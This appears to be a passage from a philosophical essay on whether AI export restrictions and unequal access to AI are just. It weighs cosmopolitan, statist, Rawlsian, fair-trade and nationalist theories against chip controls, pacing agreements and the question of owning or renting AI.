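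Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments, which have different weaknesses. The human rights argument starts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. It holds that if a technology is the only or best feasible way to secure someone's health or education, that person has a claim to it. However, this claim ends once people's basic needs are met. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also concede that in most ordinary cases, people may not yet need AI to secure their rights.

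An argument from beneficence has no such limit. In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors could have used the forceps to save mothers and babies who died. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Building frontier AI is expensive, but they reply that the cost is small compared with the possible gains. They acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters too.

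They argue from the circumstances of birth that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that sharing technology is a powerful way to reduce this unfairness. The argument applies to everyone and doesn't depend on who caused global inequality. Critics can agree that the inequality is unfair and still deny that anyone has a duty to correct it.

According to the "tree of knowledge" argument, AI companies owe something in return because they build on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research, other people's data and the work of miners and teachers. But it is hard to say what an infant or a fisherman on a remote island contributed to a language model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the argument may not support a fully universal claim unless humanity also owns natural resources in common. They argue that, in practice, sharing with everyone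 is the best way to meet this obligation because nobody can trace each person's contribution.

Finally, they argue from global economic institutions, much as Beitz and Pogge do. The world economy rests on cooperation and coercive rules, and people can't opt out of its effects. They conclude that because this economy leaves hundreds of millions hungry, those with the power to help, including technology companies, have a duty to do so.

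The central claim covers everyone, but the case for it is strongest for the very poor, because these arguments overlap most for them. A family in Chad can appeal to unmet rights, the low cost of helping them and the bad luck of their birthplace. A middle-class family in Warsaw can't appeal to unmet basic needs, and its other claims are less urgent.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that other moral considerations can outweigh the claim, and they don't think it settles how much each person should get or whether shares should be equal. They allow that inventors may deserve more than others, though not all of the benefit. They also leave the choice of mechanism open. Free access, ordinary markets, public services, new international partnerships and a trust that pays out AI profits could all play a part, though they doubt that markets alone would be enough.

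In the paper, states appear mainly as bearers of duties. Accounts of justice that focus on institutions give governments the first responsibility for securing people's rights and reducing unfair inequality. Governments can also pass the benefits of technology on to people. But the central claim concerns only what individuals should receive, so it neither gives nor denies Pakistan's government a right of its own to chips or a national model. If the government obtains the chips but ordinary Pakistanis gain nothing, their claims remain unmet. A foreign company's service that reaches all of them could satisfy those claims without any Pakistani data centre.

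The central claim is also separate from any right to a say in how AI is governed, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably have that right too. Mottley's demand that every state help shape the rules therefore needs its own defence, as does an objection to delay. The debt to past contributors, for example, gives people a share in the AI that companies build, but it doesn't obviously oblige companies to build it sooner.

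### What the view asks of an AI restriction

A cosmopolitan would judge a restriction by which people gain or lose from it and how well off they already are, rather than by its effect on national income or chip counts. A loss to the poorest would weigh more than an equal loss to the rich, and national ownership of AI would matter only through its effects on people.

A domestic AI system may do a lot for a country's people. Suppose a foreign company offers Pakistan a diagnostic service that would reach 10 million patients a year, but at the start of each year there is a 20% risk that the company or its government ends the service for good. A domestic system would reach only 4 million patients a year but would be secure. Over five years, the expected number of patients helped is about 27 million for the foreign service and 20 million for the domestic one. Over ten years, the figures are about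 36 million and 40 million. A cosmopolitan who plans ten years ahead and cares only about patients would choose the domestic system.

Some individualists think this still undervalues the state. Mikalsen (2012), in *A Cosmopolitan Defense of State Sovereignty*, draws on Kant to argue that people can be free from each other's arbitrary choices only under a public authority that makes and applies common laws. On his view, a sovereign state is itself part of justice for individuals, as well as a means of delivering medicine or income.

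Cosmopolitanism also affects who has to justify a refusal. Tan distinguishes duties of humanity, which require the rich to give away some of what is theirs, from duties of justice, which depend on whether it was rightfully theirs in the first place. The rich may attach conditions to what they give out of humanity. If access to AI is a gift of this kind, exporters can reserve it for "trusted partners" and ask everyone else to earn that trust. If poor people have a claim to benefit, the exporter has to explain why it is withholding something it owes. Tan, following the British philosopher Brian Barry, accepts that a country may withhold resources it owes when the receiving government violates basic rights or spends heavily on arms. The exporter would still need evidence about the particular buyer, and should look for another way to reach the people who would have benefited.

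Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest one such way for technologies that are useful but dangerous. Developers can keep the risky knowledge to themselves and still provide tools or services that improve people's lives. For a frontier model, this could mean withholding the model while giving clinics access to a medical service that runs on it.

### The industrialising country and the pastoral one

Rawls thought that a principle of global equality would penalise countries for choosing well. He imagined two countries with just or at least decent institutions, equal wealth and equal populations. One decides to save more and industrialise, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought that the first clearly should not have to pay a tax to the second, but that a principle of equality without a cut-off point would require payments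 for as long as the gap lasted.

In an AI version, one country spends twenty years building power stations and engineering schools, while its neighbour keeps its pastures and short working week. When AI makes the first country rich, the neighbour asks for a share.

Tan replies that Rawls treats each country as if it were one person who made a choice and must live with it. Within a society, Rawls's theory is meant to protect people from bad circumstances and leave them responsible for their own choices. But individual citizens often had no part in their country's choice. Tan borrows Beitz's comparison of these citizens to children whose parents made poor decisions, and whom we wouldn't hold responsible for their condition. If the pastoral country made its decision forty years ago and the voting age was 18, nobody now under 58 could have voted on it.

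This reply works well for the young, but less well for a 75-year-old woman who voted for the pastures and has enjoyed them ever since. Tan's own distinction between choice and circumstance gives this woman a weak claim and her granddaughter a stronger one. A cosmopolitan might therefore favour paying for schools and training over sending money to the government or to every citizen.

Rawls could answer that the granddaughter grew up under decent institutions and that her generation is free to industrialise now. That seems reasonable if she lives comfortably and lacks only her neighbours' luxuries, but much less convincing if she can't afford a doctor. Rawls allowed that a global principle with a target and a cut-off point might differ little in practice from his own duty to assist struggling societies. Both sides can therefore support helping people in severe poverty.

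His example also fits strict equality better than it fits Beitz's principle. The difference principle allows a gap to remain if closing it would leave the poorest worse off. If a tax discouraged the industrialising country from saving, and the world's poorest lost jobs and cheap goods as a result, Beitz would have a reason to lower the tax.

The pastoral country is a poor model for a country under an AI restriction, because its people could have industrialised but chose not to. A country that wants chips and can't get a licence is behind at least partly because of a decision made elsewhere. Tan, again following Pogge, criticises "explanatory nationalism", the habit of explaining a country's poverty by its own policies and overlooking global rules. Some countries would have had little AI even without restrictions, because they neglected their power grids or universities. An assessor would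 have to separate the effects of that neglect from the effects of the restriction.

### Must everyone care equally about everyone?

Steinhoff objects that if every person is equally an ultimate unit of concern for everyone, as Pogge's definition says, then a mother owes a stranger's child as much concern as her own, an idea Pogge himself calls a "non-starter". In a note to the definition, Pogge says that all children's flourishing can be equally important even though he should show greater concern for his own. Steinhoff answers that a person can consistently show greater concern for their own children while believing that all children have equal *worth*. But the definition is about concern, which is always somebody's concern, so he thinks the note contradicts it.

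He suggests limiting the requirement of equal concern to the design and running of legal and political institutions. Pogge makes a similar point elsewhere, comparing citizens to jurors, who may favour their families at home but not in court. He thinks people should also set aside national loyalties when they help design international institutions. An Indian delegate negotiating a global chip rule would then have to weigh Pakistani interests as heavily as Indian ones, though it would be surprising if the Indian government told its delegate to do so.

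Steinhoff rejects even this narrower demand. He imagines an international vote on three health schemes for children. Two would save slightly more children than the third, but only the third would save one voter's child. He says that surely she may vote for it.

Perhaps she may, but that doesn't make the third scheme fair. The parents of the children it doesn't save can still ask for a justification, and they have no reason to accept "it saves mine". The cosmopolitan argument about AI restrictions assumes only that a rule must be justifiable to each person it affects, which can be true even if negotiators are allowed to favour their own side.

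Steinhoff's criticism narrows the gap between cosmopolitans and moderate nationalists. The British philosopher David Miller thinks people should prioritise their fellow citizens, but he too denies that fellow citizens are worth more than foreigners. He and a cosmopolitan who accepts Steinhoff's repair can agree that the patient in Kano matters as much as the patient in Boston. They may still disagree about how far an American official may favour the patient in Boston when writing a rule that affects both.

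## The statist case from shared institutions and fair dealing between states

An American official might owe more to a patient in Boston than to a patient in Kano, even if both patients matter equally. The official and the Boston patient obey the same laws, pay into the same treasury and use the same courts, and some philosophers think that sharing such institutions creates additional duties. This idea is the core of statism, though writers also use the word for a quite different view about the rights of states.

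### Two views that share a name

Strict statists hold that the most demanding distributive duties apply only among people who share a state, but they usually accept that people owe foreigners help in severe need and respect for their human rights. The other view is that states or peoples can have complaints of their own, so Pakistan could have a complaint against a chip exporter in addition to those of individual Pakistanis.

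A strict statist can be a normative individualist. A doctor owes her own patients care that she doesn't owe to everyone, and she can believe this without thinking they are worth more than other people. Similarly, *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (Blake, 2001) starts from a liberal theory that is impartial between all human beings and concludes that a concern with relative economic shares applies only among people who live under the same state. According to the political theorist Arash Abizadeh, one of the main critics of this kind of argument, many followers of Rawls found it attractive because it doesn't require them to give nations any value of their own.

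One can also treat states as claimants and reject statism. The philosopher Brian Barry once thought that justice limits how unequal states may be, as Christian Barry and Laura Valentini (2009) note in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism*. Someone who holds that view cares about inequality across borders but measures it between countries rather than between individuals.

Strict statism weakens the case that a country that came late to AI can make for an equal share of what AI produces. But the view that states themselves can claim fair treatment gives that country's government a complaint of its own.

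### Nagel on laws made in the citizens' name

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended strict statism in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He thought that a state forces its members to obey its laws and also makes those laws in their name, so that they are both subjects of the system and, in a sense, its joint authors. Suppose a country's tax and school laws leave some children with far worse prospects than others. Those children's parents help uphold this arrangement, so they can ask why they should accept it.

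Nagel thought that governments don't have to justify their border and trade policies to the foreigners they exclude. Pomona College's lecture notes *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018) apply his argument to a person whom a government stops from crossing its border or selling goods to willing buyers there. In Nagel's words, "no justification is required" to explain why such a person should accept the policy, because nobody has asked them to accept it. The government need only show that it hasn't violated their basic human rights. Nagel also accepted a humanitarian duty to relieve extreme need anywhere. An exporter who followed him would have to worry about people dying because they lack a medical tool, but not about a Nigerian start-up that merely fell behind its American competitors.

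US export controls are a harder case for Nagel than they first appear. American officials make them in the name of Americans, but the controls require more of foreigners than an immigration law does. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer (one inside a single foreign country) of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Under rules of this kind, a company in Kuala Lumpur may need American permission to pass a controlled item to a customer across the street, so it has to help apply the American rule in Malaysia.

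Nagel thought that colonial rule did trigger duties of justice, because colonial subjects had to uphold the rulers' laws and the rulers meant those laws to serve the subjects' interests. The company in Kuala Lumpur has to uphold American law in one small part of its business. A government that imposes a chip ban openly to keep the United States ahead doesn't claim to serve the company's interests, but one that imposes a pacing rule "for all humanity" does. On Nagel's reasoning, the government that appeals to everyone's interests might therefore owe foreigners a fuller justification than the one that admits to serving only itself.

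That odd result is close to the main objection to his view. Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, points out that on that view a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by ruling through force alone and never claiming to act for his subjects. Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, credits this criticism to the philosopher A. J. Julius as well as Abizadeh, and adds that a highwayman who demands your money or your life has to justify himself even though he doesn't act in your name. The objection undermines the idea that an exporter owes foreigners no justification because it never asked for their agreement, though it doesn't prove that they are owed equal shares.

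In *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* ("Outside the state, no justice?"), Cohen and Sabel (2006) attack a different step. They distinguish weak statism, which holds that only duties of *equality* depend on a shared state, from strong statism, which holds that every duty beyond basic humanitarian help does. Nagel's position requires strong statism. Cohen and Sabel think duties can go well beyond charity without requiring equality. International bodies that make rules with large effects, and that countries can't realistically leave, may have a duty to hear the people they affect and give some weight to their interests, even if they don't owe them equal shares.

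This middle position fits several of the speeches at the UN. Mottley asked for every state to have a chance to shape the rules for AI, and she can defend that without claiming that Barbadians should be as rich as Californians. A defender of export controls could reply that a licensing office in Washington is not an international body and that Barbados never joined it. But the office may affect Barbados as much as some international bodies do, and Barbadians' lack of a seat there seems a poor reason to think they are owed less of a hearing.

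### Blake on coercion and autonomy

Blake bases his argument on autonomy, not on whose name the law is made in. Autonomy means having some control over the course of one's own life. State coercion threatens it by replacing people's choices with the state's. But autonomy also requires coercion, since nobody can make long-term plans without settled and enforceable rules. The state therefore can't stop coercing its citizens and must justify the coercion to each of them. Its laws on property, contracts and tax largely determine who ends up with what, so Blake thinks an adequate justification must address how much some citizens have compared with others. He argues that no international institution coerces individuals in this way, so foreigners aren't owed the same concern with relative shares.

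Whether an export control coerces a foreign buyer depends on what coercion is. It is ordinarily understood to involve a command backed by a threat. Nvidia faces a penalty if it sells a controlled chip without a licence, while a hospital in Lagos only finds that nobody will sell to it. The company in Kuala Lumpur, however, can face American penalties itself if it passes on a controlled item, so Blake's principle requires the United States to justify the rule to that company.

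But he thinks different kinds of coercion require different kinds of justification, and he makes this point about border controls. American officials might satisfy him by showing that the rule prevents serious harm and leaves people abroad with enough to run their own lives. They wouldn't have to compare the incomes of Malaysians and Californians.

Abizadeh asks what makes coercion at home so special, and finds no answer that excludes foreigners:

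- Perhaps domestic law has a deeper effect on people's lives. But border controls have such large effects that migrants sell all they own and risk death to get past them.
- Perhaps only coercion through a legal system raises questions of equality. But then a state could owe foreigners less by coercing them lawlessly.
- Perhaps what matters is that domestic law sets the basic terms of production and trade. But border controls help set those terms too.

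Chip licensing supports his last point better than migration does, because it exists to control who can buy, build and produce what. Abizadeh also points out that even if state coercion is enough to create a duty of equality, other things might create one too.

A defender of Blake could answer that the two cases differ in extent. American law governs nearly all of an American's economic life, from wages to inheritance, but it applies to the company in Kuala Lumpur in only one line of business. This seems right, but it suggests that concern with relative shares should also be a matter of degree. The more a country's economy depends on chips and models licensed by a foreign government, the harder it would be for the licensing government to say that inequality is none of its concern.

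### Sangiovanni on reciprocity

In *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007), Andrea Sangiovanni argued that citizens' duty to give each other fair shares does not depend on coercion. He imagined a state where an attack has disabled the police and army, but citizens go on paying taxes and obeying the law. The state can no longer force anyone to do anything, yet its citizens surely still owe each other fair shares.

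He thought the members of a state owe each other fair shares because of what they do for each other. By paying taxes and obeying the law, they provide one another with security, enforceable property rights and a working market. Nobody could earn a salary or build a company without these, so those who do well from them owe a fair return to everyone who helps sustain them.

Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, splits Sangiovanni's argument into two claims: that duties of equality come from reciprocity, and that the right kind of reciprocity exists only inside states. Heaney disputes the second, factual claim and uses the idea of reciprocity to argue for egalitarian duties across borders.

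On Sangiovanni's account, a one-sided export control seems to create no duty of equality. A nurse in Lagos doesn't pay for American courts or help police American streets, so an American licensing officer who turns down her hospital has no contribution from her to reciprocate.

A negotiated pacing agreement is different, because security is one of the goods Sangiovanni had in mind. Suppose 100 countries agree to limit large training runs, and each admits inspectors and gives up some chips it could have bought. A dangerous model could be trained wherever there are enough chips, so everyone's safety depends partly on Kenya and Vietnam keeping their word. If members of a state owe each other a fair return for supplying security, the parties to this agreement seem to owe each other one too. That duty would cover the agreement's benefits and burdens, but wouldn't require equal incomes in all 100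 countries.

However, this gives exporters a reason not to negotiate. By excluding Kenya from the chip market, they would avoid the obligations they would take on by asking for its cooperation. Christian Barry and Valentini find a related flaw in theories on which duties of equality arise only where people already cooperate on fair terms. An elite that imposed rules for its own benefit would then have no duties of equality to the people beneath it, although such systems produce some of the worst inequalities. Sangiovanni doesn't require the terms to be fair already, so he can condemn an unfair state, but he has more trouble condemning a rule whose purpose is to keep people out.

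### Rawls's society of peoples

Nagel, Blake and Sangiovanni can all accept that only individuals hold claims, but Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* gives peoples claims of their own. Rawls spoke of peoples rather than states because he thought traditional states pursued power with little moral restraint, whereas a people can offer others fair terms and keep to them.

To find those terms, he used his second original position, in which the negotiators represent peoples. They know their people can sustain a constitutional democracy, but not how large, strong, developed or rich in resources it is. Rawls thought they would agree on principles familiar from international law. Peoples are free, independent and equal, and parties to the agreements that bind them. They must keep treaties, respect human rights and stay out of each other's affairs, and they may fight only in self-defence. He thought that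 "decent" peoples, which aren't liberal democracies but respect human rights and consult their members, would accept the same principles.

The negotiators would also set up organisations for cooperation, including one to keep trade fair. Since nobody knows whether their economy is large or small, they all have reason to want open and competitive markets. Rawls assumed that rich countries wouldn't try to monopolise a market or form a cartel. He also thought that if peoples' joint organisations had unjustified effects on the distribution of wealth between them, the peoples should correct those effects.

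Finally, peoples must help "burdened societies", whose history, culture or lack of resources and skills prevents them from building just or decent institutions. The target of this duty of assistance is a society that can run its own affairs, and the duty ends once that target is reached, even if the society is still poor. Rawls meant his example of the industrialising and the pastoral country to show why this cut-off matters.

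An AI restriction could treat countries differently without breaching these principles. Peoples may defend themselves, and Rawls let them put pressure on "outlaw states", which threaten their neighbours or violate human rights. Refusing to sell such a state advanced chips would be a mild form of pressure. Rawls gave equal standing only to well-ordered peoples, so an autocrat who gives his subjects no say in politics could not claim it for his regime.

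A restriction that well-ordered countries used to protect their commercial lead would be much harder to defend. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *Silicon Borders* estimated that Nvidia had about 80% of the market for training chips and that three American companies had roughly 65% of the cloud market. A large market share isn't a cartel, but if the chip-producing countries agreed to ration sales so that no other country's industry could catch up, they would be doing what Rawls assumed fair traders would not do.

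American chip controls also raise a problem about equality between peoples. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) argues that they are creating a new legal hierarchy among countries. Rawls's principle protects peoples from agreements they took no part in, and an exporter could say that a refusal to sell is not an agreement at all. That defence works for a plain refusal, but less well for re-export rules, which govern what companies in other countries may do with goods they have already bought. If a democracy such as Brazil never accepted those rules, it could reasonably say that another people is legislating for it.

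A restriction could also breach the duty of assistance. A burdened society might have few trained judges and a land registry kept on paper. With good AI models, its government could have working courts in 8 years instead of 12. An exporter that withheld the models would delay what the duty is meant to achieve, so it should at least help in some other way, such as by paying to train judges and clerks. Once the courts were working, withholding the models would no longer breach the duty. Rawls might have doubted that AI would often make such a difference, because he thought a society's political culture mattered more than its wealth.

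Beitz and Pogge criticised Rawls for treating societies as moral agents with interests of their own. Beitz argued that a society's well-being has no importance apart from the well-being of its members. Pogge questioned whether treating societies this way is compatible with the individualism of Rawls's theory of domestic justice, in which the negotiators represent individuals. In the international version they represent peoples, so India's negotiator could accept a chip rule that left Indian democracy intact but made 50 million poor Indians worse off. If those 50 million had their own negotiators, at least some would object.

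Rawls could reply that a people with decent institutions can look after its own poor, and that outsiders who intervene on their behalf show it disrespect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* also points out that asking what states owe each other makes it fairly clear who should do what, since much international law already assigns duties to states. But this practical advantage is a reason to have states negotiate and pay. A cosmopolitan like the health economist in Abuja could accept it and still deny that states hold the underlying claims.

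### James on sharing the gains from trade

The American philosopher Aaron James developed a more demanding account of fair dealing between countries in *Fairness in Practice* (2012). He saw world trade as a joint practice in which countries rely on each other's markets to raise their national incomes. The "gain" is how much better off a country is than it would be with no trade, and countries that take part in the practice can claim a fair share of it. In outline, he proposed three principles:

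- *Collective due care*: trading countries must protect people from the harms of trade, so that nobody's prospects in life are worse than they would have been if their society had not traded.
- *International relative gains*: countries should gain equally, after adjusting for differences such as population and resources, unless an unequal division favours poor countries.
- *Domestic relative gains*: each country should share its gains equally among its affected members, unless there are special reasons for inequality that all of them could accept.

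Suppose two countries have the same population, resources and level of development. Trade in AI chips and services brings each of them $10 billion a year. One then restricts its chip exports, and its own cloud companies take over much of the other's business:

| | Exporter's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trade | $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Export restriction | $12 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |

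The buyer still gains from trade, but on James's account it can complain that it gets a quarter of the total when it should get half. The exporter could fix this by lifting the restriction, or by transferring $4 billion in cash or cheap access to AI, which would leave each country with $8 billion.

Suppose also that two conglomerates receive almost all of the buyer's $4 billion. The buyer's citizens then have a complaint under the domestic principle, mainly against their own government. If a translator in the buyer's capital loses her job to cheap foreign AI and ends up poorer than she would have been without trade, she has a claim to protection under the principle of due care. The restriction might even benefit her. James's account therefore allows both a trade minister's complaint about the country's share and a translator's complaint about her own life, and satisfying one doesn't satisfy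 the other.

The example covers only AI, but countries trade in many things. A country that gets a poor deal on chips may get a good one on clothing or coffee, and if its total gains from trade are fair, its complaint about chips is weaker. The exporter may also have a genuine security reason for the restriction. That could justify limiting sales, but it wouldn't obviously justify keeping the extra $2 billion that its cloud companies make as a result.

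### Applying the theories to "silicon borders"

The Cairo Review essay applies James, Valentini and Beitz to AI. It uses the term "silicon borders" for the limits a dominant country places on access to chips, models and cloud services, and describes the cloud as the most effective place to impose them. Smugglers can move chips, and nobody can recall a chip after it has arrived, but a company can cut off a customer's access to a hosted model at any time.

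In his argument about a level playing field, James held that strict intellectual property rules are fair between rich countries but unfair to developing countries, which miss out on fair gains from trade. The Cairo Review essay makes the same case against silicon borders, arguing that they disadvantage developing countries that were already behind, even if the United States aims them at China. The essay considers fairness between countries and leaves out James's domestic principle, so it doesn't address whether a developing country's poor would share in the gains.

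Valentini's argument is about individuals. She thinks Nagel and Blake define coercion too narrowly, and she replaces their focus on threats with a broader test. Under her test, one agent coerces another if it foreseeably and avoidably places more than trivial limits on the other's freedom, compared with what that freedom would be without the intervention. A chip control clearly counts as coercion under this test. Without it, Nvidia would sell to more buyers, and American officials can foresee the effect on a hospital in Lagos even if they are thinking only about China.

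Coercion in this sense isn't always unjust. Valentini gives the example of a chief executive who fires half the staff to save a company from bankruptcy. The executive coerces the employees and owes them an explanation, but may have a good one. An exporter could also have a good explanation to give the hospital.

Valentini also thinks that whole systems of rules can coerce people, even if no single agent is in charge. A poor country usually does better inside the World Trade Organization than outside it, largely because almost everyone else trades under the organisation's rules. She therefore compares the system with other possible systems, rather than with staying out, and under some of them poor countries would have more freedom. The same comparison applies to the G7's idea of "trusted partners". A country that accepted the status would get better models than one that refused, but the offer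 would be valuable mainly because the countries making it had closed off the alternatives.

The essay takes from Beitz the idea that where economies depend on each other, people must share essential resources fairly. It is less clear here whether fairness is owed to nations or individuals, because the essay discusses nations and their dependence, while Beitz's principle is about individuals. His principle could therefore be cited to support either giving each poor country its own compute or giving the poorest people access to useful services, wherever the chips are.

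The essay also argues that AI infrastructure, though human-made, increasingly works like a critical natural resource. But chips aren't unearned the way gold deposits are, even if the world depends on them, so Beitz's argument from trade still suits them better.

*Silicon Borders* also gives the security case for restrictions. Controls may keep AI from hostile militaries, and a lead of a few years may give American developers time to work on safety. The essay casts doubt on whether the controls work, because companies redesign chips to get around them and the controls give China a reason to build its own. It also warns that governments can use a security power for protectionism. It recommends narrower controls and regular checks on whether they work. It also recommends that countries in the Middle East and North Africa pool resources for shared research centres and buy AI infrastructure jointly.

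In a more ambitious reply, the essay objects to "balancing" justice against security because some claims of justice may be strict, meaning that a government can't set them aside just because doing so would be useful. That is plausible for a person's claim not to be tortured, but less so for a country's claim to an equal share of the gains from the chip trade. James's principle would then require an exporter to compensate the buyer for its lost gains, but it would be strange if the principle required the exporter to sell chips that the exporter had good reason to think a hostile army would use.

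## National self-determination and the right to development

On James's account, an exporter could settle a country's complaint about chips with cash or cheap access to AI. A nationalist might reply that money can't settle all of it. For example, Indonesians may want to decide what AI tutors teach in their schools, and a payment for lost trade doesn't give them that control.

### A claim to control

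Statists base the special duties between fellow citizens on shared institutions, while nationalists base them on a shared identity, usually built on a language, a history and a homeland. Nationalists also think, though statists need not, that a nation should govern its own future and that outsiders can wrong it by taking that control away, even if they leave its members no poorer.

David Miller's account of global justice allows for this claim. *Against Global Egalitarianism* (2005) lists three main duties: to respect basic human rights everywhere, not to exploit vulnerable communities or individuals, and to give all communities the opportunity to achieve self-determination and social justice. None requires people in different countries to have equal incomes or opportunities.

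Cosmopolitans object that country of birth is morally arbitrary. Miller replies that "arbitrary" can mean either that people didn't choose a trait or that the trait should make no difference to what they get, and that the first doesn't imply the second. Nobody deserves to be born with a disability, yet almost everyone thinks a disabled person should get extra resources. A cosmopolitan could answer that these resources make up for bad luck, while the advantages of being born Swiss add to good luck. Miller therefore also needs a positive reason to give nationality weight. His reason is that most people identify strongly with their nation, make their most important political decisions within it, and rely on compatriots for support when they are ill or out of work.

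Miller also doubts that anyone can say what equal opportunity across cultures would be. Suppose one village has a football pitch and another has a tennis court. Most people would say the two have equal sporting opportunities. But if one village has a school and the other has a church, few would say that one makes up for the other. Miller thinks people can make these judgements because they share a cultural understanding of which goods can replace which, and that the world as a whole has no such understanding.

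The dispute over owning AI raises the same difficulty. Most countries buy their airliners abroad, and few of their citizens feel less self-governing for it, but hardly any country would let a foreign company write its school curriculum. Koreans and Kenyans might disagree about whether renting a language model is more like buying an airliner or handing over the curriculum, and a nationalist would let each nation decide for itself.

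### The global minimum and national responsibility

Miller's book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) combines national self-determination with a "global minimum", a set of human rights that people everywhere can claim, including the right to have their basic needs met. Above that minimum, Miller sees nothing inherently wrong with some nations being richer than others.

Valentini (2009), in *Social liberal or cosmopolitan?*, finds a tension in Miller's account of who must provide the minimum. In her example, Anthony makes Mary destitute and refuses to put it right. Miller's view implies that Anthony owes Mary help as a matter of justice, while a bystander owes her only humanitarian help. On this view, if an unjust American restriction shut down a Chadian clinic's only diagnostic tool, the United States would owe the patients a remedy as a matter of justice, but Norway would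 owe them only humanitarian aid. If the United States refused, the patients would still have a claim of justice, but no one else would have a duty of justice to meet it.

Miller also thinks nations can be responsible for how they fare. Akhtar (2009), in a review of the book, explains that a starving person can be seen as a victim or as someone who might have done something to avoid starving. Miller applies both views to nations. He compares a nation to a team, whose members share credit for what they produce and responsibility for any damage they do. On this view, a nation that neglected its universities for decades has a weaker complaint about lacking AI engineers. Ulaş, in *Miller's Models and their Applicability to Nations*, argues that Miller's two models of collective responsibility don't fit nations. One model is a group of like-minded people, and it is hard to describe Nigeria's 200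 million people that way.

If nations are like teams, Americans share responsibility for how their government's licensing rules affect other countries. But even if the models fit, they don't make a latecomer country responsible for the effects of another country's restriction.

### Putting compatriots' security first

Nationalism supports both the latecomer that wants to build AI and the country that refuses to sell it the chips. India's claim that each nation may shape its own AI ecosystem is nationalist. By the same reasoning, if people may favour their compatriots, an American official may put American lives ahead of Indian industrial plans.

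Some nationalists offer little help in settling the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* describes the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that people learn morality from a particular community and so have special reason to protect it. When two communities need the same scarce resource, his patriot works for their own. The entry objects that a nation can survive without getting the most it possibly can. By that reasoning, national survival might justify chip controls that prevent a devastating attack, but not controls that merely keep American companies two years ahead.

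Miller sets clearer limits because he treats self-determination as a universal value. A nation may set its own priorities, even if this makes it richer than others, but it may not deprive other nations of the chance to set theirs. His example is a nation that creates global economic conditions in which others' choices are "almost completely constrained" by the need to survive economically.

That test is hard for a latecomer to meet. A refused licence that delays a Malaysian data centre by two years would fall far short of it. A latecomer would have a better case if exporters cut off chips, cloud services and models together, and the country's main industries could no longer compete without them.

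Miller's other duties limit smaller restrictions too. Because of the global minimum, an exporter can't treat a foreign patient's basic needs as just one more interest to weigh against American profits. The duty not to exploit applies when an exporter uses its stronger position to dictate terms, for example by offering a poor country chips only if it sells its minerals cheaply. Miller thinks negotiations are fair only if all sides stand to gain about the same amount if they succeed and lose about the same amount if they fail. Talks on chips between Kenya and the United States would fall far short of this standard, since Kenya has much more to lose if they fail. Miller places some hope in rich blocs that compete on roughly equal terms and check each other's power. Chinese offers of free models could help Kenya in this way.

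In his lectures *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008), Miller proposed a way for nations to share a global limit on emissions. Societies too poor to lift all their members out of poverty would not have to cut emissions, and could increase them where growth required it. Every other society would bear the same cost per person, measured in lost economic growth, and would decide for itself how to divide that cost among its members.

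Under the same rule, a pacing agreement would require nothing of Chad, but the result could be odd among richer countries. Suppose two countries have equal populations, and slower AI development costs $400 a person in the one with the leading AI companies and $100 a person in the other. Equal sacrifice would be $250 a person, so the second country would have to pay the first or accept stricter limits. Miller could avoid this by appealing to another principle he accepts, that whoever causes a harm should pay to put it right. The country whose companies create the danger would then have no claim to be paid for slowing down.

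### Owning AI or renting it

A country might own a data centre full of imported chips, a copy of a downloadable foreign model, or a model its own engineers trained on local data. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) report in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* that Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity. They argue that closing the AI divide is a duty of international cooperation rather than charity. They would judge arrangements on who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in technical standards, and whether poorer countries build capacity of their own. A country that rents AI on good terms could pass the first two tests, but it may still have no voice in standards and learn little about building AI.

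Miller's climate lectures suggest that ownership is not itself a human right. He thinks people have a right to the means necessary to meet their basic needs, but not to whichever means they prefer. For example, a nation with enough farmland to feed itself might choose to import its food, but it couldn't claim a human right to the emissions from shipping it. Similarly, if a rented service meets Kenyans' medical needs, their right to health care doesn't entitle them to a national data centre.

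Miller also wouldn't give each person an equal claim to chips. He thinks even people who believe in equal resources should compare whole bundles, because someone with less of one thing may have more of another. On this reasoning, the gap between India's and Switzerland's chip allowances under the Diffusion Rule wasn't unjust in itself. A nation's claim to own AI has to rest on what ownership adds to its control over its own affairs.

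Ownership can help to protect a language. Effoduh and colleagues point out that large companies have little commercial incentive to perfect speech recognition for Zulu or Yoruba. Masakhane, a collective of African researchers, tries to fill such gaps by sharing data and models. But the direct benefit of a good speech tool to a Yoruba trader who can't read would be the same if Google built it.

The survival of the language is harder to reduce to benefits of this kind. Suppose AI assistants work better in English, so each Yoruba student sensibly uses English for schoolwork. Thirty years later, hardly anyone writes in Yoruba, and most of the former students regret it. They could have prevented this only by acting together, but they are still the ones who lost something. The philosopher Charles Taylor goes further and holds that a nation has value beyond its value to individuals, so something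 could be lost even if the students never minded. He may be right, but this seems a weak reason to keep English tools from students who want them.

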